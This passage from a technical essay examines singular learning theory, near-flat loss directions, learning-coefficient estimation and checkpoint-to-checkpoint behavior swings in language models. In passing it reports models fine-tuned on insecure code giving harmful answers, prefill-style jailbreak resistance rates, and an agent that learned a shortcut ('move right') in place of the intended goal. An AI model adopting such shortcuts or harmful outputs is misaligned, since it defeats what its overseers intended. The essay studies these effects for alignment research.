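where dᵢ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights along eigenvector i. For the same distance moved, each direction contributes in proportion to its curvature, so forgetting of this kind must come mainly from stiff directions or from a very large number of flatter ones. The research on overtraining establishes that the stopping point and the learning-rate schedule matter, but it gives no support to the idea that unsettled directions are responsible.

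### Language models that swing between checkpoints

The largest swings between neighboring checkpoints come from the open language model OLMo3. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave it addition and subtraction problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 81 percent of these final problems after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout.

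Similar swings appeared on other tests, such as reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After this fine-tuning, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others slightly less likely.

The differences can persist after further training. Wen, Wu and colleagues compared a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which their tests had marked as strong, with one from 4.9 trillion, marked as weak. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the strong checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on difficult science questions and the weak one scored 29.8 percent. After general fine-tuning, the strong checkpoint resisted 53 percent of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, compared with 21 percent for the weak one.

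Wen, Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary optimization does not explain the swings. One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, even at a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, which should cancel any bouncing between valley walls, reduced the swings but did not remove them. These tests are good evidence that bouncing is not the whole cause, but they don't rule out slow drift along near-flat directions. The checkpoints in the example are 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,500 steps at 8 million tokens per step, and changes too small to notice in one step could add up over that many.

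They propose instead that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. As evidence, they continued training from one checkpoint on text from stretches that had strengthened either pattern-matching or real problem-solving. Each selection made the model's behavior more stable in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text left it fluctuating.

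Some differences between single checkpoints are just noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that training a model on artificial data before ordinary text seemed to add 2.93 points on a grammar test at step 10,000, but the effect averaged over six checkpoints was −0.28 points. Noise may explain a difference of two or three points between two checkpoints, but a swing from 81 percent to zero and back is far too large for that.

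*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a related effect in robot controllers. Checkpoints that succeeded about equally often on a first attempt performed differently after further training. The later checkpoints fitted their training examples more closely, and their held-out loss had risen for one part of the task, most in situations with few training examples. Some of the change was therefore ordinary overfitting, which a sufficiently detailed held-out test can detect.

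### How to test for near-flat directions

A direct test would compare two checkpoints from the same run, an earlier one that fails on some new inputs and a later one that succeeds. The first step would be to check for a loss barrier between them, like the one between the good and bad BERT models. If there is a barrier, the curvatures at either checkpoint can't describe the whole change.

If there is no such barrier, one can split the difference between the two sets of weights into a stiff part, along directions with hτ above 1, and a flatter part, along the rest. Adding each part separately to the earlier checkpoint gives two new networks. If the change in behavior comes from near-flat directions, the flatter part alone should produce it while barely changing the training loss, and the stiff part alone should not produce it. A random move of the same length along the flatter directions should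 also have much less effect than the flatter part.

Another check is how far the network moves between training times τ₁ and τ₂. Along a direction with curvature h, it should cover a fraction exp(−hτ₁) − exp(−hτ₂) of its starting distance. For h = 0.000001, going from τ = 10,000 to τ = 20,000 should cover about 1 percent. For transformers trained with Adam, the calculation must use the curvatures after Adam rescales the steps.

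The network of Carroll and colleagues is small enough for this experiment, since a thousand of its eigenvectors would take up about 11 gigabytes. Its runs also have a clear turning point, where the network starts to drift from ridge regression to memorizing. One could also restart training at that point and remove the stiff part of every update, as Song and colleagues did with image classifiers. If the network still drifted, the stiff directions could not be responsible for the drift.

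## What does singular learning theory say fixes behavior?

According to singular learning theory, learning settles on a solution because of its loss and how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. The theory's leading formulas don't include the starting weights or the length of training. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive, rather than following one network through training.

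The probabilities before any data arrive are the prior, φ(w), where w stands for all the parameters. Each training example then multiplies the probability of w by the probability that the network with those parameters gives to the correct output. After n examples, the product is φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on the examples. Dividing by the total over all parameters gives the posterior. The total over a region of parameter space is

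Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw,

and the region's free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the largest share of the posterior. If one region's free energy is 3 lower than another's, it is about e³ ≈ 20 times as probable.

### Counting the nearly optimal parameters

A region can have a low free energy because its best loss is low or because it contains many parameter settings that are nearly as good as its best one. To measure the second factor, let K(w) be the excess loss, which is the average loss over the training distribution minus the lowest possible value. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below ε.

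Suppose a model has a single parameter w, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and its excess loss is K = w². The excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the prior probability of that region is V(ε) = √ε.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts this bowl with K = a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best parameters form a cross. K is below ε when the size of ab is below √ε, and the share of the square where this holds is

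V(ε) = √ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The power of ε is still ½, although there are now two parameters. The logarithm appears because the arms of the cross get thicker toward the center. For ε = 0.0001, the cross takes up 5.6 percent of the square, while the nearly optimal region of an ordinary two-parameter bowl, a² + b², takes up 0.008 percent.

Watanabe showed that the volume follows the same kind of law for a very wide class of models. As ε goes to zero,

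V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The bowl w² has λ = ½ and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. When m = 1, halving the allowed excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the error.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, says in an interview (Filan, 2024, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that if the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. For example, with ten parameters and a loss of x₁² + … + x₈², two directions are exactly flat and λ = 4.

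Under this rule, a near-flat direction adds ½ to λ, just as a stiff one does. An excess loss of ½hw² is below ε when w is within √(2ε/h) of zero. Dividing the curvature h by a million makes this interval a thousand times wider, but its width still scales as ε to the power ½, so only the constant c changes. An exactly flat direction adds nothing to λ, and a quartic one, b⁴, adds ¼. For example, the valley ½(ab − 1)² has λ = ½ at (1, 1), and adding any positive multiple of (a − b)², however small, raises λ to 1.

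### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The volume law leads almost directly to Watanabe's formula for the free energy. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 where K is much larger. The integral Z is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is the lowest loss in the region. Taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

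If all d parameters have positive curvature, λ = d/2, and the second term is the penalty of ½ log n per parameter that statisticians have long used to compare models. For models with degenerate optima, λ can be much smaller than d/2, so the penalty for a network with a million parameters can be much smaller than 500,000 log n. The formula also holds for the neighborhood of a single solution, with a local learning coefficient in place of λ.

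The same coefficient, λ, determines how well Bayesian prediction works on held-out inputs. If the model can represent the true distribution, averaging predictions over the posterior gives an expected excess loss of about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 5 and 10,000 examples, the excess loss is about 0.0005 nats.

This is the trade-off between loss and complexity that Carroll and colleagues applied to ridge regression and memorizing. It can also produce a series of switches. Murfet describes a landscape with several solutions, in which the more accurate ones use more squares. Suppose the best one uses ten squares and has an excess loss of zero, another uses nine and has 0.001, and a third uses eight and has 0.011. Their learning coefficients are 5, 4.5 and 4. Leaving out the smaller terms, and the part of the loss they share, their free energies are:

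| Examples n | Eight squares | Nine squares | Ten squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| 10,000 | 146.8 | 51.4 | 46.1 |

The solution with eight squares is the most probable at n = 100, the one with nine at n = 1,000 and the one with ten at n = 10,000. To find where the preference switches, set the gain in accuracy equal to the cost in complexity. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write this condition as

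n/log n = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss).

For the first switch, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which gives n ≈ 280. For the second, it is 0.5/0.001 = 500, which gives n ≈ 4,200.

If two solutions have equal loss, the odds in favor of the one with the smaller λ grow as n raised to the difference in λ, so more data never reverses the preference. With λ values of 4 and 5, for example, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 examples.

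The prior, the nearest Bayesian counterpart to the starting weights, affects only the bounded terms, so in the limit of unlimited data the outcome depends only on the loss landscape. Murfet notes, however, that the bounded terms were not negligible at the data sizes used in one set of experiments.

The learning coefficient λ affects only the choice between different solutions, not the position along a near-flat direction within a single region. With enough data, the minimum along such a direction is the most probable position, just as gradient descent reaches that minimum with enough training time.

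### Measuring the learning coefficient

Mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists linear networks of any depth and several special cases with one hidden layer, and derives upper bounds for a wider class. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for models with two parameters and a polynomial excess loss.

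For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient with the kind of noisy gradient descent that Carroll and colleagues used, a method from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Each step also includes a pull back toward the trained weights w*. After enough steps, the visited weights should approximate a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

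where γ is the strength of the pull and β = 1/log n flattens the posterior so that the sampler can move farther. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

A single direction with curvature h shows why this works. Without the pull, the sampled positions have variance 1/(nβh), so they raise the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature.

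With the pull, the direction contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. If γ = 1, a direction with h = 0.01 adds 0.49 to the estimate, but one with h = 0.000001 adds only 0.002, even if the sampler runs forever. Very sloppy directions therefore add almost nothing to the estimate, as if they were flat, although each adds ½ to the exact λ. In a network with many such directions, the estimated learning coefficient can be far below the true one.

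Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which exact values are known, and found it accurate. Murfet warns in the interview that these networks are less degenerate than nonlinear ones in important ways. For language models, he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

These changes do track differences between trained networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and better accuracy on held-out images, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs. The estimates therefore distinguished networks that had nearly the same training loss, although the experiment tested them only on ordinary held-out images.

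In transformers with about 3 million parameters trained on text, changes in the estimate divide training into four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. Many of these stages coincide with changes in the networks' internal workings, according to Kurumadani's summary of this research. Murfet reports preliminary signs of similar stages in GPT-2 small.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to change what a language model learns. Their model has two layers with eight attention heads each. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the same continuation. Wang and Murfet calculated how giving each training token slightly more weight would change the posterior average of the loss associated with each head. They used the results to identify the tokens most closely tied to induction,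 most of them in repeated phrases.

They then retrained the model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each setting. Almost no induction heads formed with a multiplier of 0. Ordinary training, with a multiplier of 1, typically produced one and sometimes two. A multiplier of 4 often produced three, and the heads formed earlier.

The experiment confirms that the calculation finds the relevant training data. It doesn't test whether degeneracy determines what a network learns, because any account of training would predict fewer induction heads if the model gets no credit for predicting repeated text.

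### The case for behavior on new inputs

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with the same training loss behave differently on new inputs because they use different internal algorithms. The training data shape the loss landscape, which influences which algorithm the network learns, and that algorithm determines the network's behavior on new inputs. If different algorithms have different learning coefficients (λ), then λ can influence this behavior even though λ is defined without reference to those inputs.

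The concern here is mainly AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. The intended behavior may require many special cases, while a shortcut that works on most training examples may be simpler. By the switching calculation, a Bayesian learner can prefer the shortcut at a moderate number of training examples n, even if the intended behavior has the lowest possible loss. Training data that specify the right behavior perfectly may therefore not be enough to produce it. This argument is about Bayesian inference, and whether the same thing happens in a trained network depends on whether gradient descent favors similar solutions.

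Wang and Murfet tested the link between λ and behavior on new inputs by training a transformer to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. In the training set, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses is correctly nested, so the network can fit every example either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree only on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not correctly nested.

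The aim was to change which rule networks learn by changing the learning coefficients of the two solutions. Wang and Murfet added training strings on which both rules give the same answer, trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the rules disagree:

| Training data | Effect on the estimated learning coefficients | Mean accuracy on the new strings |
|---|---|---|
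| Original | None | 31.0% |
| With strings that are almost nested | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.4% |
| With strings whose counts are almost equal | Falls for both, more for nesting | 49.7% |

An accuracy near zero means the network counts, and an accuracy near 100 percent means it checks the nesting. When Wang and Murfet raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, none of the 100 networks learned that solution. In the third version, they meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. This did not work as planned, but the relative change still favored nesting, and more networks learned the nesting solution.

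This is the best evidence that differences in λ can predict behavior on new inputs, because the added strings don't show which rule is right. But the strings also change the gradients throughout training. A network that has only partly learned to check nesting may do badly on almost-nested strings, which could make the nesting rule slower to learn. The experiment changed both the learning coefficients and the path of training, so it can't separate their effects. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis, and they count their results as evidence for it.

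### Equal loss, equal λ, different behavior

The learning coefficient λ depends only on the loss on the training distribution. Two solutions can therefore have the same loss and the same λ but give different answers on new inputs.

The earlier linear model that reads two neighboring pixels shows this. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image, and the correct output is their shared value. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the training data perfectly, and λ = ½ at each of them. But on a new image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the weights (1, 0) give an output of 1 and the weights (0, 1) give 0.

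Here the prior determines which of the perfect solutions are more probable. If it is the same bell curve around zero for both weights, the posterior centers on (½, ½), and the average output on the new image is ½. More training images of this kind never reduce the uncertainty along the line of perfect solutions.

If the pixels differ slightly in some images, the direction along this line becomes near-flat instead of flat. One pair of weights is then best, and enough data will determine it. But that pair is best because of those slight differences, so it may be wrong for images in which the pixels differ a lot.

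According to Levine, the theory applies only to new data from the training distribution and does not ensure that the selected solution is the intended one. A standard example is a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and still did so when researchers moved the coin. Levine lists as an open problem predicting whether a network will learn to move right or to go to the coin, even for a one-dimensional version of the game and a network with two hidden units.

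Joar Skalse raised a related objection in the 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse describes a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials, with parameters arranged so that an intuitively less plausible function has a smaller learning coefficient λ than a more plausible one. A small λ therefore doesn't by itself mean that a solution is simple in a way that helps it generalize.

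Replying to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepts much of this. Murfet argues that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, not how complex the function is in itself. Murfet agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks do well on natural data, and sees its main value in explaining how internal structure emerges during training. Skalse agrees that the polynomial example is unusual and that a small λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagree about how much the theory can explain about generalization without further assumptions about how networks turn parameters into functions.

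*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) is the most direct attempt to extend the theory to new inputs. It uses the volume of parameters whose predictions match a reference network's on every possible input, instead of the volume of parameters with low training loss. In the two-pixel model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would no longer count as equivalent, because their outputs differ when the two pixels differ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures a similar volume in practice, using the difference between networks' outputs instead of the loss.

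Let C be the number of bits needed to pick out the matching parameters, meaning that they make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior. Bushnaq proves that over any sequence of N inputs, from any mixture of distributions, the total loss of Bayesian prediction is at most

C + Nε + the total loss of the reference network,

where every quantity is in bits and ε is the largest allowed difference in log probability. If a good reference network takes up a large share of the prior, a Bayesian learner can't do much worse than it does, even when the inputs change.

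The bound limits the total error, not the error on the first new input. It also assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after each prediction and updates on it. With C = 1,000, the learner could guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions that the reference network answers perfectly and still satisfy the bound. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't update this way, so the bound doesn't determine its answer when the training data are consistent with more than one.

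## How much data is needed before the asymptotic theory applies?

Near a quadratic minimum, the exact learning coefficient λ describes the posterior only once the number of training examples n is well above one over the smallest nonzero curvature. Sloppy models rarely meet this condition. In the small network that Huang and colleagues measured, the curvatures span nine orders of magnitude, so the flattest directions need about a billion times as much data as the stiffest before they count in full.

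### Two directions, one of them nearly flat

Take a model with two weights, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the excess loss

K = w₁² + δw₂²,

where δ is one millionth. Each square adds ½ to the learning coefficient, so λ = 1 exactly. The share of the square in which K is below ε follows a different law on each side of ε = δ:

- when ε is well above δ, the share is about √ε;
- when ε is below δ, the share is πε/(4√δ).

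Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the region tenfold, which is an exponent of ½. The second direction behaves as if it were exactly flat, because w₂ can take any value in the square without raising the loss noticeably. Cutting ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ shrinks the region a hundredfold, which is an exponent of 1.

After n examples, the posterior can distinguish excess losses down to about 1/n, so the second direction counts as free until n is well above 1/δ. The effective coefficient at n is the rate at which the free energy rises with log n. It equals n times the posterior average of K, and it is roughly what the sampling method estimates. Gradient descent settles the direction on a similar scale. The curvature is h = 2δ, so training leaves a fraction exp(−2δτ) of the starting distance:

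| nδ, or τδ | Second direction's share of the effective coefficient | Starting distance left after training time τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.50 | about 0 |

Most language models see each piece of text only once or a few times. In a single pass with B examples per batch, n = BT, so the training time τ = ηn/B grows in proportion to n but can be far smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 1,000 examples and 100,000 steps, n is 100 million and τ is 10,000. The posterior then constrains directions with curvatures down to about 10⁻⁸, while plain gradient descent converges only in those with curvatures above about 10⁻⁴. In directions with curvatures between these values, there is enough data to determine the position, but the network is still close to where it started.

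With many directions, the effective coefficient is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 1/n. If a spectrum has 100 directions in every tenfold range of curvature, each tenfold increase in data adds 50 to the coefficient. The complexity penalty then grows as (log n)² rather than log n, until n exceeds the reciprocal of the smallest curvature.

### Sloppy models and the limit of unlimited data

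Abbott and Machta (2023) show in *Far from Asymptopia* that inference can go badly wrong if one assumes unlimited data when there is too little for that limit to apply. They measure distances between parameter settings in standard deviations of the data, so an experiment can barely distinguish two settings that are 1 apart. In a sloppy model, the range of parameter settings is much longer than 1 in only a few directions.

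Repeating an experiment M times multiplies every length by √M. If each direction is a third as long as the one before, each additional parameter requires about nine times as much data, so the total grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Abbott and Machta note that some directions are commonly 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the most important one. Making up that difference would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

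They mainly criticize the Jeffreys prior, which weights each region of parameter space by its volume on this scale. Statisticians often treat it as neutral, and one justification for it requires unlimited repetitions of the experiment. With less data, the volume depends mostly on widths too small for the experiment to detect.

Suppose, for example, that a model's parameter space is a cone with one long direction, of length 50, and 25 thin directions whose widths grow in proportion to the position θ along the long one, up to a maximum of 1. The volume at θ is proportional to θ²⁵, so the prior strongly favors the thick end. If an experiment measures θ as 25 with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior average moves to about 26. This shift comes entirely from the thin directions, which have almost no visible effect on the data.

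Abbott and Machta found a much larger bias in sums of exponential decays. They kept the data fixed at 26 points in time and increased the number of decay rates. With 3 rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 rates, it put the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the data provided less than one bit of information about the parameters.

They compared it with the prior that maximizes the information an experiment of a given size is expected to provide. That prior depends on the amount of data and ignores differences the experiment can't detect. Adding parameters beyond the first few hardly changed its performance. In a model with four parameters, the effective dimension under this prior rose as the noise fell, and should reach four only as the noise goes to zero.

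Neural networks usually have Gaussian priors or none at all, so these exact biases need not carry over. But the problem is not unique to the Jeffreys prior, since a third prior, a bell curve in the logarithm of each decay rate, also performed worse as the number of parameters grew.

### Effective dimension in trained networks

*Learning Capacity* estimates how the effective coefficient of a real network changes with the size of its training set, n. If the held-out loss is a constant plus λ/n, its slope is −λ/n², and multiplying by −n² gives λ. The same calculation at any n gives the learning capacity, which for a quadratic minimum is half the number of directions that the data constrain.

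The researchers trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, using different subsets of the data and different random seeds. These are the estimates at the largest sizes, which were 50,000 images or 2 million words:

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| All-convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
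| Wide residual | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM | Wikipedia text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

By this measure, the data constrain about 4 percent of the directions in the wide residual network and 0.2 percent in the LSTM, an older type of language model. The capacity increased with the amount of data in every network and leveled off at large sample sizes in many of them, though not in the all-convolutional network or the LSTM.

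The leveling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the results with an S-shaped curve, which must level off. A more flexible curve gave similar estimates within the measured range, but neither fit can rule out a rise beyond it. If many curvatures lie far below 1/50,000, they would start to count only with much larger training sets. The method also uses networks trained by gradient descent instead of samples from the posterior, so it measures what training constrains as well as what the data could constrain.

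### A network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that the exact coefficient can be irrelevant at any realistic data size, even for a small network with a known singularity. The network has one input, 128 hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and the correct output is always zero. Setting all 128 output weights a to zero solves the task whatever the input weights b are. Each output weight adds at most ½ to λ, so λ can't exceed 64. Vaintrob took 64 to be the exact value.

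To find the effective coefficient at finite n, Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on that are uncorrelated with each other under the Gaussian distribution, each with a mean square of 1. The loss is then simply the sum of the squared coefficients,

c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …,

with only odd terms because tanh is an odd function. For input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly as exp(−π√k). It is about 10⁻⁷ at degree 25 and 10⁻¹⁴ at degree 101.

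Most combinations of tanh(b₁x), tanh(b₂x) and so on nearly cancel, as with sums of similar exponentials. When all the weights are zero, every curvature is exactly zero, so counting curvatures there would miss the effect, even though the loss still rises at different rates in different directions.

A polynomial term matters only when its squared coefficient is above about 1/n, which means that k is below (log n/π)². Half of these degrees are odd and each adds at most ½, so the effective coefficient is at most about

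(log n)²/(4π²).

This gives a coefficient of 5 at a million examples and 19 at a trillion. The coefficient reaches 64 only at about 7 × 10²¹ examples, roughly two billion times the 3 trillion tokens in the longest OLMo-1B run. Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient by sampling and found that it rose as the square of log n, consistent with this argument. According to the post, sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable, so the measurement could be wrong.

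### The corrected limit

The value of 64 is far too high. Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, pointed this out in a reply to the post, and Watanabe did so by email. Vaintrob accepted the correction.

Kurumadani's formula makes it easy to calculate a better value. We add the exponents of x in the series for tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on, until we reach the number of input weights, here 128. The first 11 exponents add up to 121. The remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next exponent, so the total is about 11.3 terms. Half of this is 5.65.

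In general the formula gives an upper bound, but for networks with one input it matches the previously known exact values. The formula assumes bounded inputs, unlike the Gaussian inputs in the post. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) notes that tanh networks have the same algebraic structure as a singularity built from Vandermonde matrices, which also explain why sums of exponentials are sloppy.

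The value is so low because small input weights provide a second way to get an output near zero. If all the input weights are smaller than some r below 1, the term in x^k shrinks as r^k, so the higher powers almost vanish. Restricting 128 input weights to this range reduces the volume by a factor of r¹²⁸, but it leaves only about 11 powers for the output weights to cancel. As the allowed loss goes to zero, this region contains far more volume than the region with ordinary input weights.

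Vaintrob replied that the correction doesn't change the basic issue, because the free energy still stays well below the asymptotic formula until n is very large. That is true for wide enough networks, but the correction makes the original example much weaker. By the same rough count, the effective coefficient could reach 5.65 at about 3 million examples instead of 7 × 10²¹. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, the coefficient reaches its limit of 50 only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples by this count. The amount of data needed still grows faster than any power of the width, but much more slowly than Vaintrob first calculated.

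Gerraty also disputed how general the argument is. A two-layer linear network with one input and one output computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)x, so there is only one term to cancel. In this case λ = ½ for any number of hidden units, and the amount of data needed for the theory to apply need not grow with the width. Gerraty cites *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) for similar results on some networks with a ReLU or softmax function.

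Vaintrob's post had already set linear networks aside as a special case, and Vaintrob agrees that their coefficients are low. Vaintrob adds that the coefficients are also low for activation functions whose series skip most powers of x. In the shopping problem, the prices for such a function climb quickly, so the budget buys very few items. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on the activation function, and a single tanh example can't establish how much a modern network would need.

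### Singular values without a gap

An earlier post by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), raises a problem that a corrected coefficient doesn't solve. Applying the theory in practice usually means replacing the real loss with an idealized one that has exact degeneracies. If the real loss differs even slightly, the theorem no longer guarantees the idealized result for large n. In the δ example, setting δ to zero gives λ = ½, which works well for n far below a million but fails above it.

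An idealized loss can still be useful if there is a wide gap in size between the effects it includes and those it leaves out. For instance, with curvatures of 1 and 10⁻¹², λ = ½ would be accurate over most of the range from 100 to 10¹¹ examples. Vaintrob argues that real networks often have no such gap.

The argument uses a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a fixed matrix. The outcome depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent components. If the ten largest are well above zero and the rest are exactly zero, the theory gives a simple formula once n is well above one over the square of the tenth value. But in weight matrices from real networks, most of the singular values fall roughly as i^(−α), where i is the value's position in order from largest to smallest and α is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

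With α = 0.5, the 100th and 101st singular values are 0.1 and 0.0995 times the largest, so there is no natural cutoff. The ith component becomes detectable once n exceeds roughly one over the square of its singular value, a threshold proportional to i. Ten times as much data therefore makes about ten times as many components detectable. The effective rank keeps growing until all of them are detectable, so the matrix never behaves as if it had a fixed lower rank.

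Vaintrob concludes that the singular approximation fails to predict even how the free energy grows with n. The post leaves out most of the calculation, and Vaintrob acknowledges that factorizing one fixed matrix is a loose model of training a whole network. But the absence of a gap agrees with the smooth curvature spectra measured by Bauer et al. and Huang et al.

The post's other example is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Physicists calculated its free energy using a method for systems with many interacting parts, and experiments confirmed their predictions. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. The leading term of the free energy is an integral over that distribution rather than a contribution from the neighborhood of one singular point. According to Vaintrob, this holds while n is below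 some exponential function of the number of neurons.

Vaintrob does not reject the measurements made with the theory. The sampling method still measures the nearly optimal volume at a given data size, whether that volume comes from exact degeneracies or from slight slopes. Vaintrob also concedes that a worst-case requirement of exponentially many examples is a weak objection by itself, because many theories with poor worst-case guarantees work well in practice.

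### Coefficients for finite data and finite training

One response is to accept that estimates describe a simplified version of the problem. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) split the statistics of text into patterns, or modes, by applying a singular value decomposition to the probabilities of continuations. In one strong mode, phrases such as "in response" and "in order" are followed by "to". Rare patterns give weak modes. If a phrase always has the same continuation, and that continuation never follows anything else, the strength of the mode is the square root of the phrase's frequency, so a phrase with a frequency of one in a million gives a mode of strength 0.001.

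Chen and Murfet show that, under certain assumptions, removing the weak modes from the data hardly changes the estimated coefficient. The estimate then describes the loss landscape for the simplified data. Lowering the sampling temperature brings weaker modes into the estimate. This would explain why researchers get stable estimates from networks that are not at an exact minimum of the loss on the full distribution.

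The result requires that the weak modes have little effect on the model's gradients and average log probabilities throughout the region the sampler explores. Chen and Murfet give plausible reasons for both conditions but don't prove that real transformers satisfy them. For the log probabilities, they consider the simple case in which every weak mode is a phrase with only one possible continuation. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and text with one bit of information per token, their argument works for next-token prediction when the context is longer than 33 tokens.

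Vaintrob likes this work but considers it a different project, because it simplifies the data and still explains the result by the geometry of a singular loss. The zero-function example supports that distinction, because its target has no rare patterns to remove and the weak terms come from the shape of tanh.

Another approach treats unfinished training as a source of degeneracy, even if the loss has a single exact minimum. Gradient noise can have a similar effect by hiding small differences in loss. In the δ example, if the noise were equally strong in both directions and its typical effect on the loss were well above δ, it would spread w₂ across the whole square, and more training would not narrow the spread. But minibatch noise near a good fit is usually weaker in flatter directions, so w₂ could still settle near its minimum in a long run.

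Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, turns this idea into a formula. Imagine running the same training procedure many times, with random starting weights and random noise, and stopping each run after the same number of steps. Ohzeki writes the distribution of final weights w as

q(w) ∝ φ_R(w) exp(−nL_R(w)),

where R stands for the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. L_R is an effective loss, and φ_R is a smooth factor that includes the influence of the starting weights and the noise. If L_R is smooth enough for singular learning theory to apply, it has its own coefficient λ_R, which replaces λ in the free energy formula.

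On a quadratic loss, the final weights along a settled direction with the right amount of noise have a spread of about 1/√(nh), as in the posterior, and the direction adds ½ to λ_R. Along an unsettled direction, the weights keep almost all of their starting spread, which doesn't depend on n, so the direction adds nothing if φ_R accounts for that spread. This makes λ_R half the number of settled directions, which is a sensible count.

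Ohzeki says the construction is "not a theorem for arbitrary learning dynamics". It requires the distribution of final weights to be positive and analytic (equal to its power series near each point) in the region that matters. This is plausible with the right kind of noise and a smooth activation function such as tanh, but ReLU networks need a smoothed approximation. The paper contains no experiments, and Ohzeki warns that λ_R need not rise steadily during training.

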